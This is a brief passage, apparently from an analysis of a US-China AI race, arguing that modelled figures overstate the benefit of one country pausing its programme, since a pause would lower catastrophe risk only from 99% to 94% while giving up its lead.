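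The figures probably make acting alone look better than it is, because they assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI. If both countries finish their programmes, the leader's longest pause cuts the chance of a catastrophe only from 99% to 94%. That pause would also use up the whole lead, which the United States couldn't get back if China had been racing all along.
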